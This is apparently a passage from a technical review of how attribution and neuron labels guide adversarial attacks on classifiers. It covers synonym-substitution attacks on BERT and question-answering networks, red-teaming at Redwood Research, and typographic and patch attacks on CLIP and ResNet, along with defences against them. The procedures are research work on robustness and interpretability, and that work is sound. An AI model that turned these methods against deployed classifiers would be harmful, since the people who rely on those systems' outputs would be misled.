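This order depends mostly on $\Delta P_i^*$, and less on the saliency than the method's name suggests. A word with a saliency of 0.3 gets only $e^{0.3}\approx1.35$ times the weight of a word with a saliency of zero.

In experiments by Ren and colleagues, knowing how much damage a replacement would do helped more than knowing how important the original word was. They compared PWWS with an attack that ordered words by saliency alone and one that went through the text from beginning to end. All three chose the most damaging synonym for each word. Across six combinations of model and dataset, saliency order reduced accuracy more than reading order in three, equally in one and less in two. PWWS reduced accuracy the most in all six. On film reviews, for instance, it cut one network's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50%, compared with 9.64% for saliency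 order and 10.00% for reading order. It also replaced only 3.81% of the words, against roughly 15% for the other two.

### Ranked order and random order

TextFooler's ranking seems essential to the attack. Jin and colleagues tested this by changing the same share of words but choosing them at random. With ranking, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on film reviews, 12.5% on news articles and 4.0% on pairs of sentences. With random choice, accuracy was 68.3%, 80.8% and 59.2%.

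Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, found much smaller differences. They gave every method the same permitted replacements and let each one run until it succeeded or had tried every word. The results below are for BERT on Yelp reviews, with replacements from HowNet, a database of word meanings. The last column covers only reviews on which every method succeeded.

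| How the attack chose words | Success rate | Average queries per success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.3% | 279 | 7.46% |
| Size of the gradient | 77.6% | 189 | 5.58% |
| Effect of deletion | 91.9% | 364 | 5.10% |
| PWWS | 95.1% | 1,300 | 3.11% |
| Testing every replacement at each step | 93.2% | 3,668 | 2.52% |

Ranking helped most with this combination. With replacements from another database, WordNet, attacks in deletion order succeeded on 54.3% of the Yelp reviews and attacks in random order on 53.9%. On short sentence pairs with HowNet replacements, gradient order did worse than random order, at 68.4% against 82.6%.

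The two studies are compatible because they held different things fixed. If the model is linear and the attacker may replace every word, the order of replacement does not affect the final total. The order matters when the attacker can make only a few changes, as Jin and colleagues required. Even with WordNet replacements, where the success rates were almost equal, the attack changed 11.16% of the words in random order and 9.38% in deletion order. So a good ranking mainly lets the attacker succeed with fewer changes, which keeps the altered text closer to the original.

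Ranking also takes fewer queries than an exhaustive search. For a text of $W$ words with $T$ replacements each, testing every replacement at every step takes on the order of $W^2T$ queries, while following a fixed ranking takes about $WT$. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts and a broader search for short ones. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) varies only the method of selecting words and compares the methods by success rate and number of queries.

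### Words that a model ignores

Attribution can also reveal that an important part of the input has too little influence on the model's output. In that case the attacker changes this low-scoring part, and the attack succeeds if the output stays the same when it should change.

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, looked for ignored words with integrated gradients. This method compares an input $x$ with an uninformative baseline $x'$, here the same image or table with an empty question. It adds up the gradients along the straight path from one to the other:

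$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, the difference between the model's outputs on the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$. They can detect contributions that simpler scores miss. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive if it contains "excellent" or "superb", so that $F=\min(1,x_1+x_2)$, where each $x_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. If both words are present, the gradient is zero and deleting either word alone changes nothing, so both words appear unimportant. Integrated gradients gives each word a score of 0.5. TextFooler would fail on this review because it keeps a replacement only if the model's output falls, and replacing one of the two words has no effect.

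Mudrakarta and colleagues asked a network that answers questions about images how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and it correctly answered "very". Integrated gradients gave the word "symmetrical" a low attribution score. When they asked how spherical the bricks were, the network still answered "very". They then took questions the network had answered correctly and replaced the subject with an unrelated noun that usually received a low score, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". The answer stayed the same 75.6% of the time.

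They also deleted every word except those that most often received the highest score. With "color" as the only remaining word, the network retained more than half of its original accuracy, but it retained 44.3% of it with no question at all, by guessing from the image.

The network relied on generic words such as "what" and "many", so Mudrakarta and colleagues used such words to write phrases that added nothing to the question, and put these phrases in front of it. As controls, they used phrases made of words with low attribution scores. The network's accuracy without any phrase was 61.1%.

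| Phrase added to the question | Kind of phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "what is the answer to" | attack | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | attack | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | attack | 35.5% |
| "answer this for me" | control | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | control | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | control | 55.7% |

Accuracy falls to 19% if the network must answer a question correctly with each of the three attack phrases in turn, compared with 46.9% for the three controls. The attack phrases are longer on average, which could explain part of the difference. But "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, and their results differ by 17 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that the scores identified words the network was sensitive to, although three handwritten phrases of each kind are a small sample.

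A second network, which answers questions about tables, showed the same pattern. Its original accuracy was 33.5%. Phrases made from words that influenced it, added before or after the question, lowered this to between 10.0% and 23.5%. Control phrases lowered it only to between 29.5% and 32.3%. The scores also showed that when a question asked for the most of something, the network sometimes picked the first row of the table, which works only if the table is already in the right order. On tables with altered rows, the network's accuracy fell to 23%.

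For a third network, which finds answers in a paragraph, the scores helped to predict which attacks would work. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had fooled such networks by adding a misleading sentence that resembled an answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 of these attempts. When the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, 37% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 60% of the rest. For example, the network correctly answered a question about Victoria's rank in Australia despite an added sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand. It failed when the added sentence kept the high-scoring word "Australia" and changed the words around it.

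### Highlighting words for human writers

Synonym attacks work only if the replacements preserve the correct label. When no program can check this, people have to write the adversarial examples, and attribution can help them decide what to rewrite. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They trained a classifier to detect whether a character was injured in the next sentence of a story, and paid contractors to write injuries that it missed.

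Their tool highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients. When a writer clicked on a token, the tool also listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the classifier's score. Writers needed 20 minutes on average to find a failure without the tool and 13 minutes with it. Ziegler and colleagues then retrained the classifier on the failures people had found and on paraphrases of some of them. After retraining, finding a new failure took 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it. For both classifiers, the 95% confidence intervals with and without the tool did not overlap.

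The tool clearly saved time, but the experiment can't show how much of the saving came from attribution. The sorted list of replacements came from running the classifier on each candidate, a search that requires no explanation of the classifier. Isolating the effect of the highlights would require giving some writers the list without highlights, or with highlights on random words. Ziegler and colleagues left a comparison of the tool's parts to future work. They also found that their own researchers could write more blatant failures than the contractors did with the same tool, partly because the researchers used different heuristics. A writer's ideas about what might confuse the classifier evidently mattered too.

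### Choosing an attribution method

When an attacker ranks words by deleting them and measuring the change in the model's output, the change may be due to the broken grammar as well as the missing word. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) warns that deletion and simple saliency scores can be unfaithful to the model, and lists integrated gradients among the alternatives. Another alternative is LIME, which removes many different combinations of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) tries LIME in place of the usual ranking by output scores.

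Deletion remains popular because it needs little access to the model. It can improve attacks even on language models that act as classifiers but don't reveal their probabilities, according to *Confidence Elicitation* (2025). The attacker asks the model how confident it is and ranks each word by how much deleting it changes the stated confidence.

For an attacker with access to the model's weights, gradients are a better guide than some more elaborate scores. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) compares four ways of ranking words for the reverse task, finding the words that an attacker has already changed. Gradient attribution located them best. Attention rollout, which combines the attention patterns from all layers of a transformer, did notably worse when the attack had replaced whole words. Attention patterns show where information can flow, but a word may receive a lot of attention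 without having much effect on the output.

Even gradients are a poor guide in some settings. Attribution tools have done badly at locating trojan triggers, and a developer can alter a model so that its gradients highlight irrelevant words. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) found that integrated gradients were the most resistant to this manipulation.

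## How do labelled neurons in image models lead to pictures that fool them?

Attribution scores rank the existing parts of an input, which helps an attacker decide what to change. An attacker can also use a labelled neuron to decide what to add. Suppose one neuron is active on both sharks' mouths and baseballs, and its activation raises the logit for "great white shark". Adding a baseball to a photograph of another sea animal should then push the network towards "great white shark".

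### Activation atlases

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found this overlap in the image classifier InceptionV1 by mapping what one of its layers represents. They ran a million labelled photographs from ImageNet through the network and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each. They arranged these activation vectors on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, divided the plane into a grid, and averaged the vectors in each cell. They then used feature visualisation to synthesise a picture for each average.

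They estimated how much an activation vector $h$ contributes to the logit of class $c$ with

$$h\cdot\nabla_h\,\text{logit}_c$$

which treats the later layers as if they were linear. To compare two classes, they put the pictures that supported one class on the left and those that supported the other on the right. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", one picture on the scuba side was round, shiny and metallic. It resembled an air tank, but its activations also strongly supported "steam locomotive", so they tried adding a steam locomotive to a photograph of a snorkeller.

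The baseball came from comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark". A small baseball in the corner of a whale photograph changed the label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Carter and colleagues think the network uses the same detector for a ball's red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. A third patch, showing noodles, pushes "frying pan" towards "wok". They attribute this to the training photographs, which probably show noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. Noodles and woks don't look alike, so this is a correlation in the data and not a confusion between similar shapes.

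For each comparison, Carter and colleagues tested ten patches on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The patches produced the intended label about two-fifths of the time, or half the time when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They also tried patches of random noise, to check whether the patches worked merely by covering the original object. Optimised adversarial patches are far more reliable, as they acknowledge, and many class comparisons gave them no usable patch. But they found these patches by using the atlas, without knowing beforehand what to look for.

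### Logical formulas and captions

Someone has to look through an atlas by eye. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated the description of single neurons in a network that recognises scenes, such as corridors and swimming holes. They used photographs in which people had marked every object, part and colour. For each neuron $n$, they searched for a logical formula $L$, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", that is true of the same pixels on which the neuron is strongly active. Their measure of agreement was

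$$\text{IoU}(n,L)=\frac{\text{number of pixels where } n \text{ is active and } L \text{ is true}}{\text{number of pixels where } n \text{ is active or } L \text{ is true}}$$

The search starts with single concepts, adds one concept at a time with AND, OR or NOT, and keeps the ten best formulas at each step. An earlier method had labelled one neuron "bullring", but the search showed that it responds to many kinds of sports field. Longer formulas raised the average agreement from 0.059 for one concept to 0.099 for up to ten, which is still low. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 31% were polysemantic.

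These neurons lie just before the network's output, so the weight between a neuron and a class measures how much the neuron supports that class. The attacker picks a neuron with a large weight and a suspicious formula, then adds or removes what the formula describes. For example, one neuron that supports "clean room" responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the label from "corridor" to "clean room". Another neuron supports "swimming hole" and responds to water that isn't blue. Recolouring the water blue changed the label from "swimming hole" to "grotto".

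Mu and Andreas tried the same pictures on three other networks trained on the same scenes. The blue water fooled many of them, but the igloo did not. Mu and Andreas concluded that the water example reflects a bias in the training data, while the igloo example is specific to one network. Very small pasted objects did not change the original label.

A formula can only contain concepts that somebody has marked in the photographs. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed this restriction with a method called MILAN, which writes a caption for each neuron. They collected 60,000 descriptions from people who looked at the image regions that most activated 20,000 neurons, and trained a captioning model on them. For a new neuron with top regions $E$, MILAN chooses the description $d$ that maximises

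$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

The first term favours descriptions that a person would probably give to these regions. The second penalises descriptions that people give to neurons of all kinds, so "dog noses" can score higher than "objects".

A neuron whose caption mentions very different things may be one that an attacker can exploit. Hernandez and colleagues found a neuron with a caption about animals and vehicles, pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, and got the label "amphibian". In ImageNet, "amphibian" means an amphibious vehicle, so the label was nearly right for the pasted object. The result is therefore poor evidence that the neuron's two concepts interfere, although they present it as a confusion between vehicles and animals. Their more informative finding is that removing neurons with such mixed captions lowered ordinary accuracy less than removing random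 neurons did. A neuron could therefore cause strange mistakes without mattering much on normal photographs.

### Written words

CLIP, the OpenAI model that matches images with text, has an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a caption into a vector in the same space. Training brings the vectors of matching pictures and captions close together. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the caption whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's.

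Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that many neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to a concept in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. This suggested that an attacker could activate such a neuron by writing a word on the object. In a typographic attack, text in a picture makes the model choose a label that matches the text instead of the object. For instance, the model classifies an apple as an iPod when a paper label on it reads "iPod".

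Goh and colleagues measured how often this works by printing the same text in eight fixed places on 1,000 photographs and classifying them with a linear model that takes CLIP's activations as input. They found some of the texts by inspecting neurons and others by trying short class names one by one.

| Text | Intended label | How they found the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
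| "trash" | waste container | inspecting neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | trying class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | inspecting neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | inspecting neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These results are stronger evidence about CLIP's ability to read than about any one neuron, because anyone who knew that CLIP reads text could have guessed that "trash" would lead to "waste container". Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, suggested research on typographic attacks once it was clear that CLIP used text to classify images. A better test of the neuron labels would be a prediction that few people would make without having seen what the neurons respond to. For example, the neuron that responds to "trash" and to waste containers also responds to necklaces, so a picture of a necklace should also push CLIP towards "waste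 container".

Some knowledge in CLIP doesn't correspond to any single neuron. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, reports that CLIP can often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, although researchers found no San Francisco neuron. An attacker who works only from neuron labels would miss whatever CLIP represents across several neurons.

Typographic attacks also work on newer models that answer questions about images. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) studies attacks that use each text only once in a set of pictures, and considers how similar each text is to the picture it appears on.

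### How a neuron in CLIP affects the output

In the networks that Mu and Andreas studied, one weight connects a neuron to a class. Most neurons in CLIP aren't connected so simply. The versions of CLIP that Gandelsman and colleagues studied are transformers. They divide a picture into patches and keep a vector for each patch, plus an extra vector, the class token, which becomes the output. Attention heads move information between these vectors, and layers of neurons then add to each vector separately.

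A neuron's direct effect is what it adds to the class token itself. In CLIP this is almost the same for every picture, so it reveals little about what the neuron detects. Ablating the neuron doesn't help much either, because CLIP's redundancy hides the result. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured a second-order effect, which follows the neuron's contribution through one later attention head and then straight to the output. For neuron $n$ and image $I$, it is

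$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{h}\Big(\sum_{i} a_{h,i}(I)\,p_i(I)\Big)\,P\,W_h\,w_n$$

Here $p_i(I)$ is the neuron's activation at token $i$, and $a_{h,i}(I)$ is how much the later head $h$ attends from the class token to that token. The vector $w_n$ is what the neuron writes when it is active, $W_h$ is the transformation the head applies to what it moves, and $P$ maps the result into the space that images and captions share. The outer sum runs over all heads in later layers, and the inner sum runs over all tokens.

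Only the part in brackets depends on the picture. If the neuron has an activation of 2 at some patch and a later head gives that patch 10% of its attention, the patch adds 0.2 to the weight on the head's fixed vector $P\,W_h\,w_n$. The formula leaves out the neuron's effects on where later heads attend and on which later neurons activate.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the importance of these effects by replacing them with their averages and measuring how well CLIP still classified ImageNet photographs. In a version of CLIP with 12 layers, the neurons in layers 8 to 10 mattered most. Each neuron had a substantial effect on fewer than 2% of images. On the remaining images, replacing its effect with the average hardly changed accuracy, but doing so on the 100 images where the effect was largest reduced accuracy considerably.

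The effect of a neuron also lies close to a single direction $r_n$, so that

$$\phi_n(I)\approx x_n(I)\,r_n+b_n$$

where $x_n(I)$ is a number that depends on the image and $b_n$ is a constant vector. CLIP's accuracy barely fell when they replaced every effect in a layer with this approximation. In layer 9, the direction accounted for 48.2% of the variation in the second-order effects, compared with 11.0% when they measured effects by ablation. About half of the variation therefore lies outside the direction. It makes little difference to the labels of ordinary photographs, though it could make more difference to unusual ones.

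Because images and captions share a space, Gandelsman and colleagues could describe each direction in words:

$$r_n\approx\sum_j \gamma_{n,j}\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

$M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$ is CLIP's vector for word $t_j$, and the weights $\gamma_{n,j}$ are zero for all but a few of the 30,000 most common English words. The top words for one neuron include "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and the pictures where its effects are largest show both boats and cars. A few words describe a neuron only roughly, but CLIP regained nearly all of its original accuracy when each neuron had 128 words or phrases.

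### From words to pictures

The attack uses words that share neurons with the wrong class. In Gandelsman and colleagues' example, the true class is "cat", the wrong class is "dog", and one of the shared words is "elephant". The procedure has five steps.

1. Subtract the vector for the true class from the vector for the wrong class. The result, $v$, points from "cat" towards "dog".
2. Choose the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions are most closely aligned with $v$, whether they point along it or against it.
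3. Give each word $j$ the score $s_j=\sum_n \gamma_{n,j}\langle v,r_n\rangle$, where the sum covers the chosen neurons. Remove synonyms of the wrong class and keep the 25 highest-scoring words.
4. Ask a language model to write short scenes that contain the true class and as many of these words as possible, but not the wrong class.
5. Have an image generator draw ten pictures of each of ten scenes, and ask CLIP to choose between the two classes.

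For example, if one neuron pushes towards "dog" with strength 0.5 and has a weight of 0.3 on "elephant", it contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the score of "elephant". If a second neuron pushes against "dog", with strength −0.2, and has a weight of −0.4 on "elephant", it contributes −0.2 × −0.4 = 0.08. The total score is 0.23.

Gandelsman and colleagues ran the procedure three times for each pair of classes and discarded pictures that showed the wrong class or lacked the true one. The table gives the average number of successes per 100 generated pictures, with the standard deviation in brackets. The first column lists the true class, then the wrong one.

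| Classes | Second-order effects | Similar words | Effects measured by ablation | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, deer | 22.7 (0.5) | 3.3 (0.9) | 6.3 (4.8) | 0.3 (0.5) |
| bird, frog | 8.0 (4.5) | 5.0 (2.9) | 1.0 (1.4) | 0.3 (0.5) |
| ship, automobile | 7.0 (4.5) | 1.3 (0.9) | 0.0 (0.0) | 1.3 (1.9) |
| ship, truck | 5.7 (0.9) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| horse, automobile | 5.3 (1.9) | 1.0 (1.4) | 2.8 (3.7) | 1.0 (1.4) |

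The second-order method did best on every pair. Its average over the five pairs was 9.7, against 2.1 for similar words, 2.0 for ablation and 0.6 for random neurons. Still, at least 92 of every 100 pictures failed for every pair except dogs and deer. The difference between the methods was clearest for ships and trucks, where none of the three baselines succeeded at all.

### Mixed concepts or correlated ones?

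Suppose adding an elephant to a picture of a cat makes CLIP answer "dog". The elephant may activate neurons that respond to both elephants and dogs, and these neurons may push the output towards "dog". But the elephant might instead favour "dog" over "cat" through many parts of CLIP at once, in which case the neuron descriptions would merely reflect a correlation that exists throughout the model. Both explanations predict that the picture will fool CLIP.

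The similar-words baseline, which picks words whose text vectors lie close to $v$, rules out part of the second account. But it uses only the text encoder, and the image encoder may have correlations that the text encoder lacks. A closer control would be to take photographs of many objects, find those whose image vectors lean towards the wrong class, and write scenes containing them, without examining any neurons.

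Gandelsman and colleagues also made attribution maps of the pictures that fooled the model. The added objects contributed most to the wrong answer, and the object from the true class contributed least. This is good evidence that the added objects caused the mistake, but it doesn't identify the neurons responsible. The attack's success doesn't support the description of any particular neuron either, because each word's score combines 100 neurons.

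A more direct test would start with the successful pictures and average out the neurons whose descriptions contain the added words. If CLIP then labelled the pictures "cat", but still labelled them "dog" when an equal number of other neurons were averaged out, the mistake would depend on the neurons named in the explanation. Trying the pictures on separately trained models would also help trace the mistake's source. Mu and Andreas's results suggest that a mistake many networks share probably comes from the data, while one that only a single network makes more likely comes from the particular way it combines concepts. Mu and Andreas also warn against treating a neuron's description as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

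Gandelsman and colleagues have other evidence that their descriptions relate to what the neurons detect. They picked the 200 neurons most closely aligned with a class name and averaged their activations in each patch of a picture to map where the object was. These maps classified 78.1% of pixels correctly as object or background, slightly better than the previous best method at 76.5%. So the neurons tend to be active where the object is, although this doesn't test whether they mix the class with the other words in their descriptions.

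Sparse autoencoder features have the same ambiguity. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show in *From Activation to Intervention* that two features can be most active on nearly identical images and regions but represent different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. They raised or lowered one feature while leaving the rest of the model's representation unchanged, then decoded the altered representation back into a picture. The visible difference indicates what the feature encodes.

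To check whether this helps, they asked a language model which of two new images would activate a feature more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. For features of the vision model DINOv3 on bird photographs, written descriptions gave 62.8%, so an attack that relied on them alone would often target the wrong property. The most strongly activating images gave 66.3%, and adding the altered pictures raised this to 68.2%. Adding images that barely activate the feature instead raised it to 73.0%, and all three kinds of image together gave 74.8%. For DINOv3 features on general ImageNet photographs, however, the altered pictures slightly reduced accuracy.

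### Finding the parts of CLIP that read

Researchers can also use typographic attacks to test a claim about which neurons or attention heads in a model process text. If the claim is correct, disabling those components should make the attacks fail while leaving object recognition intact.

Hernandez and colleagues carried out an early version of this test on an ordinary classifier. They trained it on photographs, half of which had the correct label printed in the corner, then tested it on photographs with random labels. Its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% without misleading text. MILAN's captions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons they examined. They ranked these neurons, and deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 percentage points. When they ranked all the neurons in the same way, without using the captions, the gain was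 below one point. They had used the misleading photographs to decide how many neurons to delete, but choosing the number with ordinary validation photographs still gave a gain of 3.1 points.

Later work on CLIP used sparse autoencoders and attention heads to defend against typographic attacks. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that 10–15% of the features in deeper layers could be used to steer the model, and achieved the best results at the time against these attacks. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) identified a circuit of attention heads that carry information about text to the class token. Ablating this circuit improved performance on attacked images by up to 19.6% without retraining. A revised version, *Dyslexify*, raised the figure to 22.06%, while reducing accuracy on normal images by less than 1%.

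That method finds heads by where they attend. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) object in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* that this doesn't establish what the heads encode. They trained a transcoder with a separate encoder for each attention head, so that every feature belongs to one head, and looked for two signs that a head reads text.

The first sign is that the images which activate a feature have little in common except their text. One such group contained the words "Tamron" and "Tabor" in otherwise unrelated pictures. Liu and colleagues measure this by the average similarity of the images' CLIP vectors, which is low for text features and high for features such as one that responds to Siamese cats. To measure the other sign, they add text to unlabelled images at known positions and calculate whether more attention to those positions would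 strengthen the feature. Neither measure requires anyone to label the features.

They then shifted the attention of the most text-related heads away from the image patches and onto the class token. Across five versions of CLIP and four sets of typographic attacks, this recovered up to 46.9 percentage points of accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most about one point. That small drop suggests the intervention didn't simply disrupt all of CLIP's vision, which would have damaged ordinary accuracy too. The result is strong evidence that these heads carry the influence of written words, but weaker evidence that the individual features inside them are described correctly, because the intervention acts on whole heads and would work equally well if some of the descriptions were misleading.

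## Can attacks made of recognisable objects reveal what a classifier has learned?

Mu and Andreas started with a description of a neuron and built a picture from it. Researchers can also work in the opposite order, searching for something that fools the network, describing it in words, and checking whether the description predicts other mistakes. This doesn't require labelling any neurons, but the attack has to be something people can describe.

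### Why pixel-level changes are hard to interpret

Studying the change that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon would not show a person how to alter a picture of a different panda. Visible changes can also be hard to learn from. In 2021, Casper and colleagues optimised the pixels of a patch so that a classifier would mistake bees for flies. The patch had fine, high-contrast patterns but no object that a person could name. It worked, which proves that the classifier has a weakness but reveals little about what the classifier has learned about bees or flies.

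They took their idea of a more informative attack from the ringlet butterfly, whose wing spots look like eyes and startle predators. The spots work on different predators, against different backgrounds and from different angles, and they are easy to describe. If an attack on a classifier had the same properties, researchers could use it to form a hypothesis in words about what the classifier has learned, and they would have some reason to expect the hypothesis to hold for new pictures.

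### Searching through an image generator

Casper and colleagues therefore changed the activations inside an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. They used BigGAN, which has a generator that turns random numbers into a picture and a discriminator trained to distinguish generated pictures from photographs. Changing an internal layer of the generator tends to alter whole shapes and textures, so the search for an attack mostly produces things that look like parts of pictures.

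The attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the activations of an internal layer, lets the generator finish the picture, and pastes the result into a photograph as a square patch. Every step is differentiable, so the attacker can follow the gradient from the classifier's output back to $\delta$. The search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{CE}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

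where $A$ is the photograph $x$ with the patch at location $l$ after a random transformation $t$, and $C$ is the classifier. The cross-entropy $L_{\text{CE}}$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that $C$ gives to the target class. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.03 when it is 97%.

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over many photographs, locations and transformations such as blurring, rotation, noise and changes of colour and perspective. A pattern that works only on one photograph or in one position therefore barely lowers the loss.

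The second part of the loss controls what the patch looks like:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\lambda_1\,TV+\lambda_2\,L_D+\lambda_3\,H-\lambda_4\,L'_{\text{CE}}$$

- $TV$, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so this term discourages fine patterns.
- $L_D$ is large when the discriminator recognises the patch as generated, which pushes the patch towards looking realistic.
- $H$ is the entropy of a second classifier's output for the patch alone. It is low when that classifier is confident in one label, so this term favours patches that resemble some definite thing.
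- $L'_{\text{CE}}$ is the second classifier's cross-entropy for the target class. The minus sign rewards patches to which this classifier gives a low probability of being the target.

Casper and colleagues call the last three "disguise" terms. They are meant to make the patch informative, not to trick people. If a patch that turns bees into flies just showed a fly, its success would reveal little about the classifier. The search determines what the patch resembles instead. For example, one patch for the class "pufferfish" looked like a crane (the bird).

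The disguise was imperfect in that case, because the crane had some of the colouring and patterning of a pufferfish. These may matter more when the patch is small and the bird's details are hard to make out. But anyone who knows the target is a pufferfish is more likely to notice a resemblance.

### How well the patches work

Each patch was a quarter of the picture's width and a quarter of its height. Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the method on ResNet50, a classifier trained on ImageNet, using 250 patches for each version and random target classes. They excluded any patch that the classifier labelled as the target class when it was shown alone. The least effective version was the one without the generator or the disguise terms, which optimises pixels as Brown and colleagues did.

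As a baseline, they shrank real photographs of the target class and pasted them in as patches. With these patches, the classifier's mean confidence in the target class was only 0.0024, so the synthetic patches do not succeed merely by adding a small picture of the target.

They also made 100 new patches, printed the ten that worked best, and photographed each beside nine objects, such as a banana and a backpack. The mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, more than half of what the same patches achieved digitally. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.318. A typical patch would probably do worse, since only the best ten were printed.

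### The bee and the traffic light

To find out what the classifier had learned, Casper and colleagues left out the disguise terms, generated patches for a chosen pair of classes, and looked in them for things that resembled real objects. The patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured balls, so they hypothesised that the classifier treats a bee together with such balls as a fly.

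Researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, choosing a traffic light because it is a real object with coloured discs. The classifier's label changed from "bee", with 55% confidence, to "fly", with 97% confidence. Because the photograph was an ordinary one, a hidden pattern from the search cannot have caused the change.

However, a person had to look at the patches and think of a traffic light. Casper and colleagues also selected among objects and pictures, so this is weaker evidence than a single planned attempt would have given. The classifier was not very sure about the bee to begin with. A traffic light is a dark box as well as a set of coloured discs, so pasting in billiard balls, or a traffic light with its lamps off, would help to show which property matters.

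The hypothesis is only about coloured balls next to a bee. When Casper and colleagues searched for patches that would make the classifier mistake traffic lights for flies, the patches looked different. The patches' dependence on the original picture may be an advantage over feature visualisation. When the researchers used feature visualisation to synthesise images that strongly activated the outputs for "bee" and "fly", they found little in the fly images that resembled a traffic light.

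Their patches also suggested that adding something blue would make the classifier label an Indian elephant as an African one, and pasting in blue objects had that effect. The synthesised images of African elephants were no bluer than those of Indian elephants. Such images show what is typical of a class, and similar classes share most of their typical features. An attack can reveal which features make the classifier choose one class over the other. This comparison rests on the researchers' own reading of a few images for four pairs of classes, so it is suggestive at best.

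Another way to get a describable attack is to limit what the attacker can draw. Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, optimised one or three black curves on top of a picture, made the doodle as small as possible, and had people copy it by hand. They shifted and distorted the curves at random during the search so that imprecise copies would still fool the classifier. One doodle of three small circles made a classifier label a helicopter as an aeroplane. Drawing three small circles on other pictures of helicopters fooled the classifier too. Anyone can test this rule, although it doesn't explain why circles have this effect.

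### Replacing the person who chooses the object

In 2022, Casper and colleagues automated the step from synthetic patch to natural object. Their method is called SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. For each pair of classes, it works as follows:

1. Create 30 synthetic patches with the generator and keep the ten that most raise the probability of the target class.
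2. Run these patches and 265,457 ordinary images through the classifier, and record the activations in the layer just before the output.
3. Compare each image's activations $u$ with each patch's activations $v$ by their cosine similarity, $u\cdot v/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$. Discard any image for which the target class is among the classifier's ten most likely labels, then keep the 300 closest matches.
4. Paste these 300 images into 50 photographs of the original class, at random positions, and keep the ten that most raise the probability of the target.

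The comparison gives more weight to the most successful synthetic patches and to activations that the patches have in common. It uses the classifier's activations because images that people see as unrelated may have similar effects inside the network. Someone who sees coloured balls might think of a traffic light and overlook a better match. The comparison also saves computation, because pasting every ordinary image into 50 photographs would require about 13 million runs of the classifier for each pair of classes.

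Casper and colleagues tested SNAFUE on all nine hand-made copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of. It found successful patches for each, in most cases showing objects similar to those in the original attack. They then tried to make the classifier mistake each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for each of the five classes it most often confused with that class. In 963 of these 5,000 attacks, the best natural image produced the target label at least half the time. The number would probably be somewhat lower on photographs that weren't used to select the best image.

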